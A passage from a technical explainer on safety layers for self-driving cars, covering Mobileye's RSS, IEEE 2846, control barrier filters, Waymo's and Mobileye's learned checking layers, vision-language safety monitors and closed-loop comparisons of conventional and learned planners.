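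Hidden road users are the hardest part. A car that allowed for a vehicle at any speed behind every building could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets it assume that hidden road users move at reasonable speeds, and the speed chosen can determine whether the car can pass a hidden spot at all. Suppose a pedestrian may step out from behind the stopped van, 2 m from the path of a passing car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². In a laboratory study listed by IEEE (2022), an engineering association that writes standards, people walked at up to 1.8 m/s and jogged at up to 4 m/s. A walker would take 1.11 s to reach the car's path. The car must either get past in that time or be able to stop short, which limits its speed to 2 × 6 × (1.11 − 0.5), or 7.3 m/s. A jogger would arrive in 0.5 s, just as the car began to brake, so no speed would be safe, and engineers who want the car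 to pass the van have to assume that nobody will run out.

### From Mobileye's formulas to a standard

Mobileye offered RSS to the rest of the industry as a starting point. When the IEEE took up the work, *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* (Tom's Hardware) described the goal as a mathematical model that engineers could verify and adjust to local driving. *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* (Fierce Electronics) reports that about 30 organizations took part, including Waymo, Uber and Nvidia.

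The standard they published in 2022, IEEE 2846, lists which aspects of other people's behaviour a safety model must assume limits for in a set of common situations. In car following, for example, the model must assume some maximum braking for the car ahead. The standard does not require RSS or any other formula. The IEEE's overview, written shortly before final approval, gives these limits as symbols without values. Jack Weast, who chaired the working group and was one of Koopman's two co-authors, says in IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles* that regulators should choose the values, just as they choose speed limits. A companion document from 2024 gives guidance on finding these values. According to IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard leaves out perception errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

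Regulators have also set a few numbers. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a table of time gaps. A car at 60 km/h must stay 1.6 s, or 26.7 m, behind the one in front, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal database. With the assumptions used above, RSS would give 17.2 m for a car that brakes at 6 m/s² and 30.2 m for one that brakes at 4 m/s². The IEEE's overview quotes a German rule that caps the assumed braking of the vehicle ahead at 10 m/s². Using 10 instead of 8 m/s² in the example at 20 m/s would lengthen the two distances to 45.4 m and 27.0 m.

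Regulation 157 also contains two models of a careful driver that authorities use to decide which crashes an automated car should have been able to prevent. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), from the European Commission's research centre, compares them with RSS. In all three, the simulated driver does nothing until there is danger and then brakes fully, whereas a good human driver eases off early. The researchers' own model includes this anticipation, so fewer crashes counted as unpreventable. It also classified real traffic situations best and went into a proposal to amend the regulation.

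In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety argument and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer can use RSS to support its safety argument but still has to justify the parameter values it chooses.

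### Correcting a command gradually

A Simplex switch brakes hard at the last safe moment, as abruptly as the driver models in Regulation 157. A control barrier function instead allows corrections of any size between none and full braking.

Engineers first choose a quantity h that is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of safety. A filter then limits how fast h may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

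The larger the margin, the faster the vehicle may use it up. At the edge, h may not shrink at all. The constant α, measured per second, sets how early the filter begins to act. Of all the commands that respect the limit, the filter picks the one closest to the command the learned driver gave:

minimize (u − u_learned)², subject to the limit on h

For the stopped van, the command u is a deceleration and the margin is the distance left over after full braking, h = d − v²/(2b). The distance d shrinks at a rate v, while braking at u shortens the stopping distance, so h changes at a rate of −v + vu/b. Putting this into the limit gives

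u ≥ b(1 − αh/v)

If the van is 25 m away, the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 6 m/s², and α = 1 per second, the stopping distance is 18.75 m and h is 6.25 m. The filter then requires braking of at least 6 × (1 − 6.25/15) = 3.5 m/s². It doesn't intervene if the learned driver is braking at 4 m/s², but it raises braking of 2 m/s² to 3.5 m/s².

The table compares the filter with the previous section's switch, which acts at 20.8 m. In each row the car is still travelling at 15 m/s.

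| Distance to the van | Braking the filter requires | Braking after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | None | None |
| 30 m | 1.5 m/s² | None |
| 25 m | 3.5 m/s² | None |
| 20.8 m | 5.2 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

If the learned driver ignored the van, the filter would start to brake at 33.75 m and the deceleration would peak at about 4.9 m/s². That is easier on the passengers and the driver behind. The car would then roll towards the van ever more slowly without touching it, so in practice engineers would measure d to a point a few metres short of the van.

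A gentler correction has to begin earlier, so it affects more drivers who need no help. The learned driver from the previous section, which brakes at 5 m/s² from 30 m, would never trigger the switch at its dry-road setting, but the filter would already be braking lightly from 33.75 m, a mild false intervention. Raising α to 2 delays the start to 26.25 m, and lowering it to 0.5 brings it forward to 48.75 m. With a very large α, the filter acts like the switch again, doing nothing until the margin is gone and then applying full braking.

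The filter also depends on the same assumptions as the switch. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the car needs 37.5 m to stop. A filter that assumes 6 m/s² would start braking at 33.75 m, which is too late.

For moving traffic, engineers can define h as the actual distance minus the RSS distance. Finding a suitable h is harder when the problem includes steering and several obstacles. In the van example, the filter never requires more than 6 m/s² while h is positive, so the car can always carry out the command. With two obstacles, there may be no command that satisfies every limit, and the vehicle then needs another fallback.

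Dharmadhikari, Khedekar and colleagues (2026), in *The Unified Autonomy Stack*, use a control barrier filter as the last resort on flying and four-legged robots. Their software first plans a path around the obstacles on a map that the robot builds as it moves. Because the map may be wrong, a learned policy also steers around obstacles using depth measurements. The filter runs last and can correct a command that would still lead to a collision. The team at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology ran the robots in an underground mine, a forest and a ship's cargo hold, among other places. In one experiment they put new obstacles on a path the robot had already planned, and the navigation software avoided them. Because that software includes both the learned policy and the filter, the result supports having several layers more than it supports the filter alone. A walking robot also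 needs far less room to stop than a car.

### When rules conflict

A rule for one danger may contradict a rule for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule that would make a car speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind. If the car ahead brakes at the same moment, the rules would require speeding up and slowing down at once.

The basic rules avoid conflicts between responses to different road users by only limiting acceleration or sideways movement along the car's own route. The software can therefore work out the response to each road user separately and apply the strictest limit, which satisfies all the others. Where two roads meet at an angle, one response may be to brake and another to stop moving sideways, and the car can do both. This solution works logically but is less convincing physically, because the tyres may not have enough grip for both on a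 slippery bend.

A car that swerves to avoid a fallen motorcyclist may have to cross a solid line. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* (RSS) gives avoiding the crash priority over lane markings, as long as the car does not cause a different crash. This ranking settles one conflict, but traffic law contains many more. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the original RSS rules are equations without a formal logic, so engineers cannot derive everything that follows from them. The paper rewrites the rules as obligations and permissions, which makes their consequences easier to check, but it does not cover general traffic law.

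### Blame and harm

RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but not that it is never in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no stronger guarantee is possible, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent the cars around it from hitting it. But how RSS defines causing a crash matters a great deal to people outside the car. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and the car has a green one, RSS allows the car to approach at normal speed. If the pedestrian then steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS, although a slower car might have hit the person less hard or not at all.

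Sometimes nobody involved in a crash is to blame. A car may be following another at a safe distance when the leader swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. At 30 m/s, even a car braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, and drivers on busy motorways often leave less. RSS permits the shorter gap because the follower may assume that the leader is keeping its own safe distance. If the leader isn't, the follower may hit the stationary vehicle without having broken a rule, while the leader hits nothing.

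Mobileye's main reply is the fifth rule, which requires the car to brake or swerve to avoid a crash if another road user fails to respond properly, even though the crash would not be the car's fault. This duty applies only if the car can avoid the crash without breaking any of the basic rules, and the car plans the manoeuvre by assuming that the other driver will carry on as before. The proof that nobody crashes if everyone follows the rules does not cover a driver who ignores them.

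Mobileye has since added a statistical requirement. According to the paper summarized in aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the average time between failures must be at least as long as for human drivers, and the company must disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. With these requirements, Mobileye largely concedes the objection. Developers cannot tell from a proof that the car is blameless how many people it will injure, so they have to count injuries as well.

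### How much caution to build in

Cautious assumptions make the car safer but may make it impractical. If every car were 5 m long and travelled at 20 m/s, a lane could carry about 1,590 cars an hour with 40.4 m gaps, compared with about 2,670 with 22.0 m gaps. On a real road, other drivers would also move into the larger gap. RSS makes those drivers responsible for not cutting in, but the automated car would still have to drop back each time to restore its distance.

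*ScenePilot* (2026) calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative. To generate difficult test scenarios, it replaces them with a physical limit that assumes cars react instantly and brake as hard as they can. For two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes, that limit is zero, so the whole distance in the example at 20 m/s is an allowance for slow reactions, acceleration and weaker brakes. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs outside the vehicle. If sending data back and forth adds 0.1 s to the reaction time, the 22.0 m distance grows by 2.8 m.

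The braking need not be harsh. *Vision Zero* (2019), another Mobileye paper, shows that RSS keeps its guarantee with other braking profiles, and uses one to brake preventively in human-driven cars. This partly answers the complaint about all-or-nothing reactions, though a car that brakes more gently must start braking sooner.

Changing the assumptions to suit the conditions would help more. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, each with its own limits on braking. The software can then prove that a short distance is safe on the dry motorway without allowing for ice. When the temperature is near freezing, it would switch to the icy limits before a bridge, even if it had detected no ice. The proof holds within each part, but the vehicle may choose the wrong part, a risk that Koopman and colleagues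 acknowledge they treat probabilistically.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that any limits fixed at design time will be unsafe or too cautious in some situations, so it uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to adapt them to the scene. The formulas stay conventional, but a learned component now supplies the numbers their guarantee depends on. If the network mistakes a wet road for a dry one, a rule that assumes braking of 6 m/s² will allow a distance of 22.0 m when the car needs 40.4 m.

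## The case for a safety layer that is itself learned

*VLM-CASE* uses a network to supply a number for a rule engineers have already written, but some hazards have no such rule. Suppose a police officer at a junction raises a hand to stop traffic while the light is green and the lane ahead is empty. The car is a safe distance from everything around it, so neither RSS nor a Simplex switch would make it brake. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that both methods, like control barrier functions, work on distances and speeds. They were not designed to detect when a driving model has misunderstood a direction or hallucinated part of a scene.

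A safety checker can have trouble with a closed lane or a burning car because the cones may leave a gap wide enough to drive through, and the road beside the fire may be clear. Engineers who favour a learned safety layer argue that a checker has to recognize what such scenes mean before it can judge a trajectory through them, and that this requires a trained network.

This argument supports learned recognition more clearly than a learned checker. A network could detect an officer's raised palm, and a written rule could then forbid the car to enter the junction. This works for situations that engineers list in advance, so the case for a fully learned checker depends on the situations missing from their list.

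### Waymo's foundation model and validation layer

Waymo runs the best-known system of this kind. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes a "foundation model" with three parts:

- The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs objects, their attributes and embeddings quickly enough for immediate reactions.
- The Driving VLM is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. It is the slow part. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, it can prompt the car to turn around or take another route even though the lanes are clear.
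- The World Decoder combines the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a map and generates the car's trajectories.

The model's parts exchange embeddings, so training can send errors back through the whole model. The model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, which a checker can use to test a trajectory while the car is driving. Waymo's largest models are too big for a car, so the company installs smaller ones trained to reproduce their behaviour.

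According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, a separate "AI-based" onboard layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and can stop a plan that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer draws on reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo uses this layer because purely end-to-end systems did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Axios adds that strict standards favour Waymo commercially, because it has a long head start.

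Waymo's posts leave out most of what an engineer would need to assess the layer:

- which of its parts are learned, and which prevails if a learned judgement conflicts with a written limit
- whether it has its own perception or relies on the objects that the Sensor Fusion Encoder reports
- where it runs (Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes two computing engines, either of which can take over from the other, but this is no help if both run software with the same flaw)
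- what the car does after a veto
- how often the layer intervenes, and how many of those are false interventions.

The safety layer's independence from the model it checks matters most. According to the December post, the World Decoder also generates "signals for trajectory validation", so the model that proposes a trajectory also contributes to checking it. Waymo does not explain what these signals are. If they include the positions of objects, a cyclist whom the encoder overlooks will be missing from both the plan and the check, which would be a common-cause failure. If they only supplement a separate perception system, the layer could still catch the error. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes doesn't show whether the layer is independent, because it applies to the whole vehicle.

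The same question arises for the Critic, an AI system that looks for bad driving in Waymo's recordings and simulations. Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework", but it builds the Critic from the same foundation model as the driving software.

### Reasoning with a knowledge graph

Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, tried to give a safety layer knowledge of traffic without using a vision-language model, because such models can be slow and can hallucinate. Their driver is TransFuser++, an end-to-end network that outputs a target speed and ten path points a metre apart. A supervising component checks each plan in four steps:

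1. It enters the nearby vehicles, lanes and traffic lights into a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them.
2. Written rules add conclusions, and the rule with the highest priority wins. By default the car has right of way at a junction. It loses this at a red light, or on any colour if an ambulance is approaching, but regains it once it is already in the junction.
3. These conclusions shape a risk field, a map of how dangerous each spot is. The risk from another vehicle is A·exp(−½[(x/σₓ)² + (y/σᵧ)²]), where x and y are distances along and across that vehicle, and σₓ and σᵧ set how far the risk spreads. A is 3 for a car of medium risk and 4 for an ambulance. A junction where the car lacks right of way adds up to 4, and an oncoming lane adds 3.
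4. The component predicts where the network's path would take the car at intervals of 0.15 seconds and adds up the risks at each position. If the highest total exceeds 0.7, a model-predictive planner takes over and searches for a low-risk trajectory using the same field.

Such a layer could also prevent sensible maneuvers. Using the oncoming lane to pass a stopped van scores at least 3, far above the threshold, and the published rules make no exception for a blocked lane, so the layer would override a network that tried to pass.

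Janssen and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator with a car or an ambulance running a red light. Their 160 scenarios covered every combination of four intersections, five speeds from 35 to 55 km/h, four starting distances and the two vehicle types.

| Scenarios with | TransFuser++ alone | TransFuser++ with the safety layer | TransFuser v6, a newer network, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
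| A collision with a vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| A collision with a tree or fence | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The car outside its lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The reported 89% reduction in collisions counts only collisions with vehicles. With collisions into trees and fences included, crashes fell by 75%, from 48 to 12, and the newer network did better than that without a safety layer. The seven new crashes all happened at the same intersection, where the planner steered away from the other vehicle along a curve too tight for the car to follow.

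The system also ran slower than real time, and the simulator supplied the other vehicles' speeds and identified the ambulances. Telling an ambulance from a van is the kind of judgement a learned safety layer is supposed to provide. Written rules can make good use of that information, but the experiment did not show how a real car would get it.

### Mobileye's slow layer

Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) introduces a large vision-language model that interprets complicated scenes and passes structured guidance to the planner, but produces no trajectories. A fast system governed by formal safety rules still handles collision avoidance, so there are no generative models "in the safety loop".

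Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that Shashua explained the division to investors with the example of an officer who blocks a lane and signals to a car. The fast system, which runs dozens of times a second, keeps the car from hitting the officer. The slow layer recognizes the gesture as an instruction and changes the driving policy, for instance by making the car yield more readily or avoid overtaking. This layer doesn't have to respond in real time, so it could run in the cloud.

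Shashua describes the slow layer as not safety-critical, which is true if safety means keeping a proper distance from other road users. But an officer may be stopping traffic because of a gas leak or a washed-out road, and distance rules do not protect against a danger that the sensors do not register as an obstacle. Mobileye's division limits the harm that a hallucinating network can do, but if the slow layer misreads the officer's gesture, nothing in the safety layer corrects it.

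### Who checks the checker?

Engineers can trust a Simplex safety controller because it is simple enough to verify. With a learned checker, one network that nobody can verify is checking another. Thirumalai told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", as a warning against relying on a single driving network. The warning applies equally to a network that checks one.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined how well one such model, NVIDIA's open driving model Alpamayo 1.5, interprets traffic. The model writes a short explanation with each trajectory. The researchers judged 50 of 150 explanations unreliable, and 43 of those cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane. Explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes. The researchers chose the examples to cover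 many kinds of situation, so the overall rate does not apply to ordinary driving.

Even when the explanation was reliable, the trajectory did not match it in 26 of 100 cases. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. A monitor that looked for mismatches caught most of the unsafe trajectories in these 100 cases, but false alarms were common.

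A more direct approach is to show a vision-language model a planned trajectory and ask whether it is safe. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew each trajectory onto the camera image and asked two open models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, whether it was safe. In simulation, the models flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the trajectories that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds.

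To calibrate the answers, Marques and colleagues then trained a small classifier on each model's internal numbers to estimate the probability of a collision, and set the alarm threshold using trajectories known to cause one. In the simplest version of the method, engineers rank 99 such trajectories by estimated probability, from highest to lowest, and set the threshold at the 90th. A new dangerous trajectory then has at most a 10% chance of not triggering the alarm, provided it comes from the same mix of situations as the 99. Marques and colleagues also gave more weight to scenes that resembled the current one.

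After calibration, the two monitors caught 89.6% and 88.4% of the dangerous trajectories, but they also raised alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe ones. Cosmos-Reason2 raised about 2.6 false alarms for every correct one, in a test where 16% of the trajectories were dangerous. Dangerous trajectories would be far rarer on the road, so the ratio would be far worse, and a car that braked at every alarm could hardly drive.

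This still partly answers the objection, because a checker with a known error rate does not need a proof. But the rate is known only for familiar situations. Marques and colleagues tested on new scenarios, where their guarantee did not strictly hold, although the miss rate stayed close to 10%. The miss rate might be much higher in stranger scenes, and strange scenes are the reason for having a learned checker.

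A known miss rate is also less useful if the checker tends to fail when the driving network does. Suppose the driving network proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 100,000 hours. A checker that independently catches 90% of these would reduce the rate to once in a million hours. If half of them occur in situations where the checker also fails, perhaps because both networks learned from the same recordings, and the checker catches 90% of the rest, the rate is about once in 180,000 hours.

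The best reply to the objection is to restrict what the learned checker may do. If every trajectory must pass both a simple conventional check and the learned one, the network can reject trajectories but cannot override a rejection by the simple check. When the network misses a hazard, the car is no worse off than with the simple check alone. When it raises a false alarm, the car slows down unnecessarily, which is a real drawback and sometimes a danger, but the simple check's guarantee still holds without anyone having to verify the network.

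*VLM-CASE* comes close to this arrangement. Its network chooses from a few labels, such as dry, wet or snow, and a table converts the label into the grip that the safety formulas assume. When a simulated car ahead braked hard to a stop, the system succeeded in all 54 runs, while the same controller with limits fixed for a dry road in clear weather succeeded in 44. However, the network had trained on images from the same simulator, in the same kinds of weather. Engineers could remove the danger of wrongly labelling a road dry by allowing the network only to tighten limits that are already safe for the conditions, though this would lose some of the benefit.

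One-way authority doesn't work when an officer waves the car through a red light, because the network then has to lift a restriction, and a mistake could send the car into cross traffic. The safety layer could let the network suspend the traffic rule but not the distance rules, so the car would still brake for any crossing vehicle it detected. Someone would still have to show that the network rarely detects a wave where there is none. *Vision and Language* (2026) likewise describes the hard part as reliably turning what such a model recognizes into safe action. In its case studies, the clearest safety benefits came when a person wrote the instruction.

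### Too slow for the last moment

Vision-language models are also "too slow for real-time control," according to Waymo, which says that on their own they lack spatial awareness.

*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how long Alpamayo 1.5 spends on each stage of its computation. The model encodes images from several cameras, processes thousands of image and text tokens, generates its reasoning one token at a time, and then refines a trajectory in eight steps. This takes 717 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, including 272 milliseconds for about 16 tokens of reasoning. *FlashDrive* cuts the total to 151 milliseconds, partly by reusing work from earlier video frames and drafting several tokens at once.

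A car's own computer may be much slower. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) timed five driving models on a vehicle's computer while it also ran its usual software. The median delay ranged from 980 milliseconds for DriveVLA-W0 to 4,531 milliseconds for Alpamayo 1.5. The table shows how such delays affect a car that holds 15 m/s until the model responds, then brakes at 6 m/s².

| Model and computer | Time to answer | Road covered while waiting | Total distance needed to stop |
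|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, sped up, workstation | 0.15 s | 2.3 m | 21.0 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, workstation | 0.72 s | 10.8 m | 29.5 m |
| DriveVLA-W0, loaded vehicle computer | 0.98 s | 14.7 m | 33.5 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, loaded vehicle computer | 4.53 s | 68.0 m | 86.7 m |

If a van were stopped 60 m ahead, the last of these systems would respond after the collision. These are also typical delays, but a safety layer has to meet its deadline every time.

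Delay is also a problem for general-purpose models. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had several of them drive a Toyota Corolla around a course of cones at no more than 3.5 m/s. The car kept moving while the model worked out its next command. GPT-6 Astra, the only one to finish, took 4 minutes and 44 seconds from its first command to complete the 127 m course, an average of less than 0.5 m/s. A common mistake was acting on out-of-date images.

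A checker could be faster than a driving model because it doesn't have to write out its reasoning or generate a trajectory. Without those two stages, Alpamayo 1.5 would take about 330 milliseconds on the workstation. A small network trained only to flag dangerous trajectories could be much faster, but it would lack the broad knowledge that makes vision-language models attractive for unfamiliar scenes.

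The delay matters little for an officer who is visible from 100 m away, since a car at 15 m/s takes more than six seconds to reach the officer. But if a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the car needs 18.75 m to stop, which leaves 0.08 seconds to detect the pedestrian and decide to brake. Even the sped-up version of Alpamayo 1.5 takes almost twice that long.

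## Do conventional planners drive worse than learned ones on the same perception?

Engineers who want a conventional planner and those who would learn everything both use neural networks for perception, but they disagree about what should choose the trajectory. A fair test would have each type of planner drive using the output of the same perception network, and count the crashes. Until recently, hardly anyone had run that test. Most studies either scored plans against recorded drives or gave the conventional planner perfect knowledge of its surroundings.

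### Why a recorded drive is a poor yardstick

An open-loop test measures how far a planner's proposed trajectory, computed from recorded data, lies from the one the human driver took. No vehicle drives the proposed trajectory. Suppose the recorded driver passed a stopped van at 15 m/s with half a metre of clearance. A plan that passes 0.6 m closer would hit the van with an error of only 0.6 m. A plan that brakes and stays behind the van avoids the collision but ends up several metres from the recorded position.

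Open-loop tests also hide how errors build up. Every recorded image shows the view from the human driver's position, so a planner that drifts towards the kerb is back in the middle of the lane at the next step. In a closed-loop test, the next input comes from wherever the planner's commands have taken the car.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared conventional and learned planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. They trained a small network called PDM-Open, which receives the car's recent motion and the centreline of its route but nothing about other road users. It scored 86 out of 100 in open loop, more than any of the elaborate networks they tested, but only 50 to 54 in closed loop. The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula from 2000, scored 38 in open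 loop and 76 to 77 in closed loop.

### PDM-Closed and its perfect perception

The Intelligent Driver Model sets the car's acceleration to

a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s\* the distance the car should keep. Engineers choose a and δ by hand. On an empty road the car speeds up until v approaches v₀. When s shrinks to s\*, the last term alone cancels the 1 and the car slows down.

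Dauner and colleagues built a complete planner, PDM-Closed, around this formula:

1. Find the centreline of the route on the map.
2. Run the formula at five target speeds and three sideways positions, which gives 15 proposals.
3. Simulate each proposal for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps their speed and direction.
4. Score the proposals for collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and pick the best.
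5. Brake hard if even the best one would collide within two seconds.

In closed-loop tests on 1,118 scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 92 to 93. The best learned planner scored 72 to 73, lower than the formula alone. A version of PDM-Closed with an added neural network won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The network changed only the points on the planned path more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller never uses. It therefore doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the nearer points too, the closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

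PDM-Closed had several advantages that a real car lacks. The simulator supplied the exact position of every object and a detailed map, and the planner's scoring function closely resembled the benchmark's. The planner also could not change lanes, but this rarely lowered its score in ordinary nuPlan scenarios. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced a harder benchmark, interPlan, with parked cars, jaywalkers and dense traffic. PDM-Closed was still the best planner, but it scored only 42. It got past the parked car in only the easiest of ten overtaking scenarios, which had no oncoming traffic.

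### A braking rule on UniAD's detections

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) required the perception to come from a network. Its simulator renders camera images from reconstructed nuScenes drives and inserts a car that the vehicle will hit in about four seconds unless it reacts. Avoiding the crash earns 5 points. A crash at speed v earns 4(1 − v/v_r) points, where v_r is the impact speed without any reaction, so halving the impact speed earns 2 points.

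They compared UniAD, the end-to-end research model, with a rule that keeps the car's speed constant but brakes if UniAD's perception detects an object less than two seconds ahead and within 2 m to either side.

| Planner, all on UniAD's perception | Average score | Crashes with stationary car | Crashes with oncoming car | Crashes with crossing car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule | 2.65 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
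| UniAD's network alone | 0.73 | 88% | 98% | 80% |
| UniAD with its hand-written optimizer | 1.84 | 35% | 92% | 79% |

The rule had the best score but crashed about as often overall as UniAD with its optimizer (70% versus 69%). It avoided most stationary cars but hit every moving one, though at lower speeds. Braking alone cannot prevent a head-on collision with a car that keeps coming.

UniAD's failures with stationary cars are hard to blame on perception, which found the car in at least 97% of cases at distances of 5 to 25 m. The planner kept driving towards a car that the same model had detected. Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consists of ordinary drives without imminent crashes. The optimizer also moved each point of the trajectory separately, which in some runs made the car steer into the obstacle and accelerate.

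Learned planners can beat the rule. VAD, another end-to-end model, scored 2.75 after the team added an optimizer like UniAD's, against 2.67 for the rule on VAD's own perception. With oncoming cars, a later network in *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) scored 2.38, against 1.80 for the rule on UniAD's perception. However, the rule cannot steer, so it is a weak representative of conventional planning.

### Sixteen planners in UniAD's place

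Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested complete conventional planners. Look ran the whole UniAD model with its published weights on every frame and replaced only its final plan. The planners received the objects UniAD detected, its forecasts of their motion and its estimate of the drivable area, along with the car's own motion and a command to turn or go straight. They had no detailed map. Like UniAD, they sent six points at half-second intervals to the same controller.

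Each planner combines a way of finding a path with a way of turning it into a trajectory. The four path methods are:

- a reference line that follows the road and ignores obstacles
- A\* on a grid of half-metre cells
- hybrid A\*, which searches only paths that a car can drive
- RRT\*, which grows a tree of random drivable paths.

There are four trajectory methods. The lattice planner samples many smooth curves and picks the best-scoring one without a collision. The optimizer adjusts steering and acceleration over three seconds, starting from several initial guesses. The distance-time search keeps the path fixed and looks for a speed profile that avoids the other vehicles. The dynamic window method considers the arcs the car could start within half a second and rejects any on which it could not stop in time.

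The tests took place in HUGSIM, a simulator that Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) built from real drives in four datasets. It renders what the cameras would record from the tested car's current position and can insert other cars. Some of these follow a lane, and others drive aggressively. For each aggressive car, the simulator predicts where the tested car is going, generates possible paths, and picks one that comes as close to the tested car as possible while avoiding everyone else.

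HUGSIM's score for a run is

route completion × average over time of [no collision × on the road × weighted mean of time to collision and comfort]

Look reports the score on a scale from 0 to 100. A vehicle that completes half the route and averages 0.8 on the score's other components gets 40. The table gives the scores over 436 scenarios, in which UniAD's own planner scored 32.0.

| Path method | Lattice | Optimizer | Distance-time search | Dynamic window |
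|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A\* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A\* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT\* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen conventional planners beat UniAD's planner, and seven did worse. Each difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so six of the gains and two of the losses exceed two standard errors. The average over all sixteen is 33.5, barely above UniAD, so the result supports a particular kind of conventional planner more than conventional planning in general. The two strongest planners both search for a path that the car can physically follow, then run the optimizer on it.

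Picking the best of sixteen after the test overstates the winner's gain, but a gain of almost ten points is too large for that to be the full explanation. Look also tuned the planners on nuScenes, not on HUGSIM. But the winner's results on nuScenes and nuPlan were unremarkable, and an engineer choosing from those results would have picked the lattice on the reference line, which gained only 2.8 points in the test.

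The nuScenes results also show that open-loop collision rates depend heavily on how the test is done. The lattice planner collided more often than UniAD's planner on one common test (0.75% against 0.28%) but less often on a stricter one (0.14% against 0.53%). Most of the lattice planner's extra collisions on the first test came from two scenes where the test had misplaced the outline of a stationary car.

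### Standing cars, oncoming cars and cars that attack

Hybrid A\* with the optimizer gained most where another car was standing still or coming towards the vehicle.

| Inserted car | Hybrid A\* with optimizer | UniAD's planner | Gain and standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
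| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steers at the vehicle | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner in 13. The textbook planner's Hybrid A\* search treats most standing cars as obstacles and looks for a way around them. It ignores a stopped car that is in the middle of the lane and pointing along it, which may only be waiting in traffic, and leaves that car to the optimizer. For moving cars, the optimizer compares the vehicle's planned position with the other car's forecast position at each moment, and it can make the vehicle wait, follow or move over.

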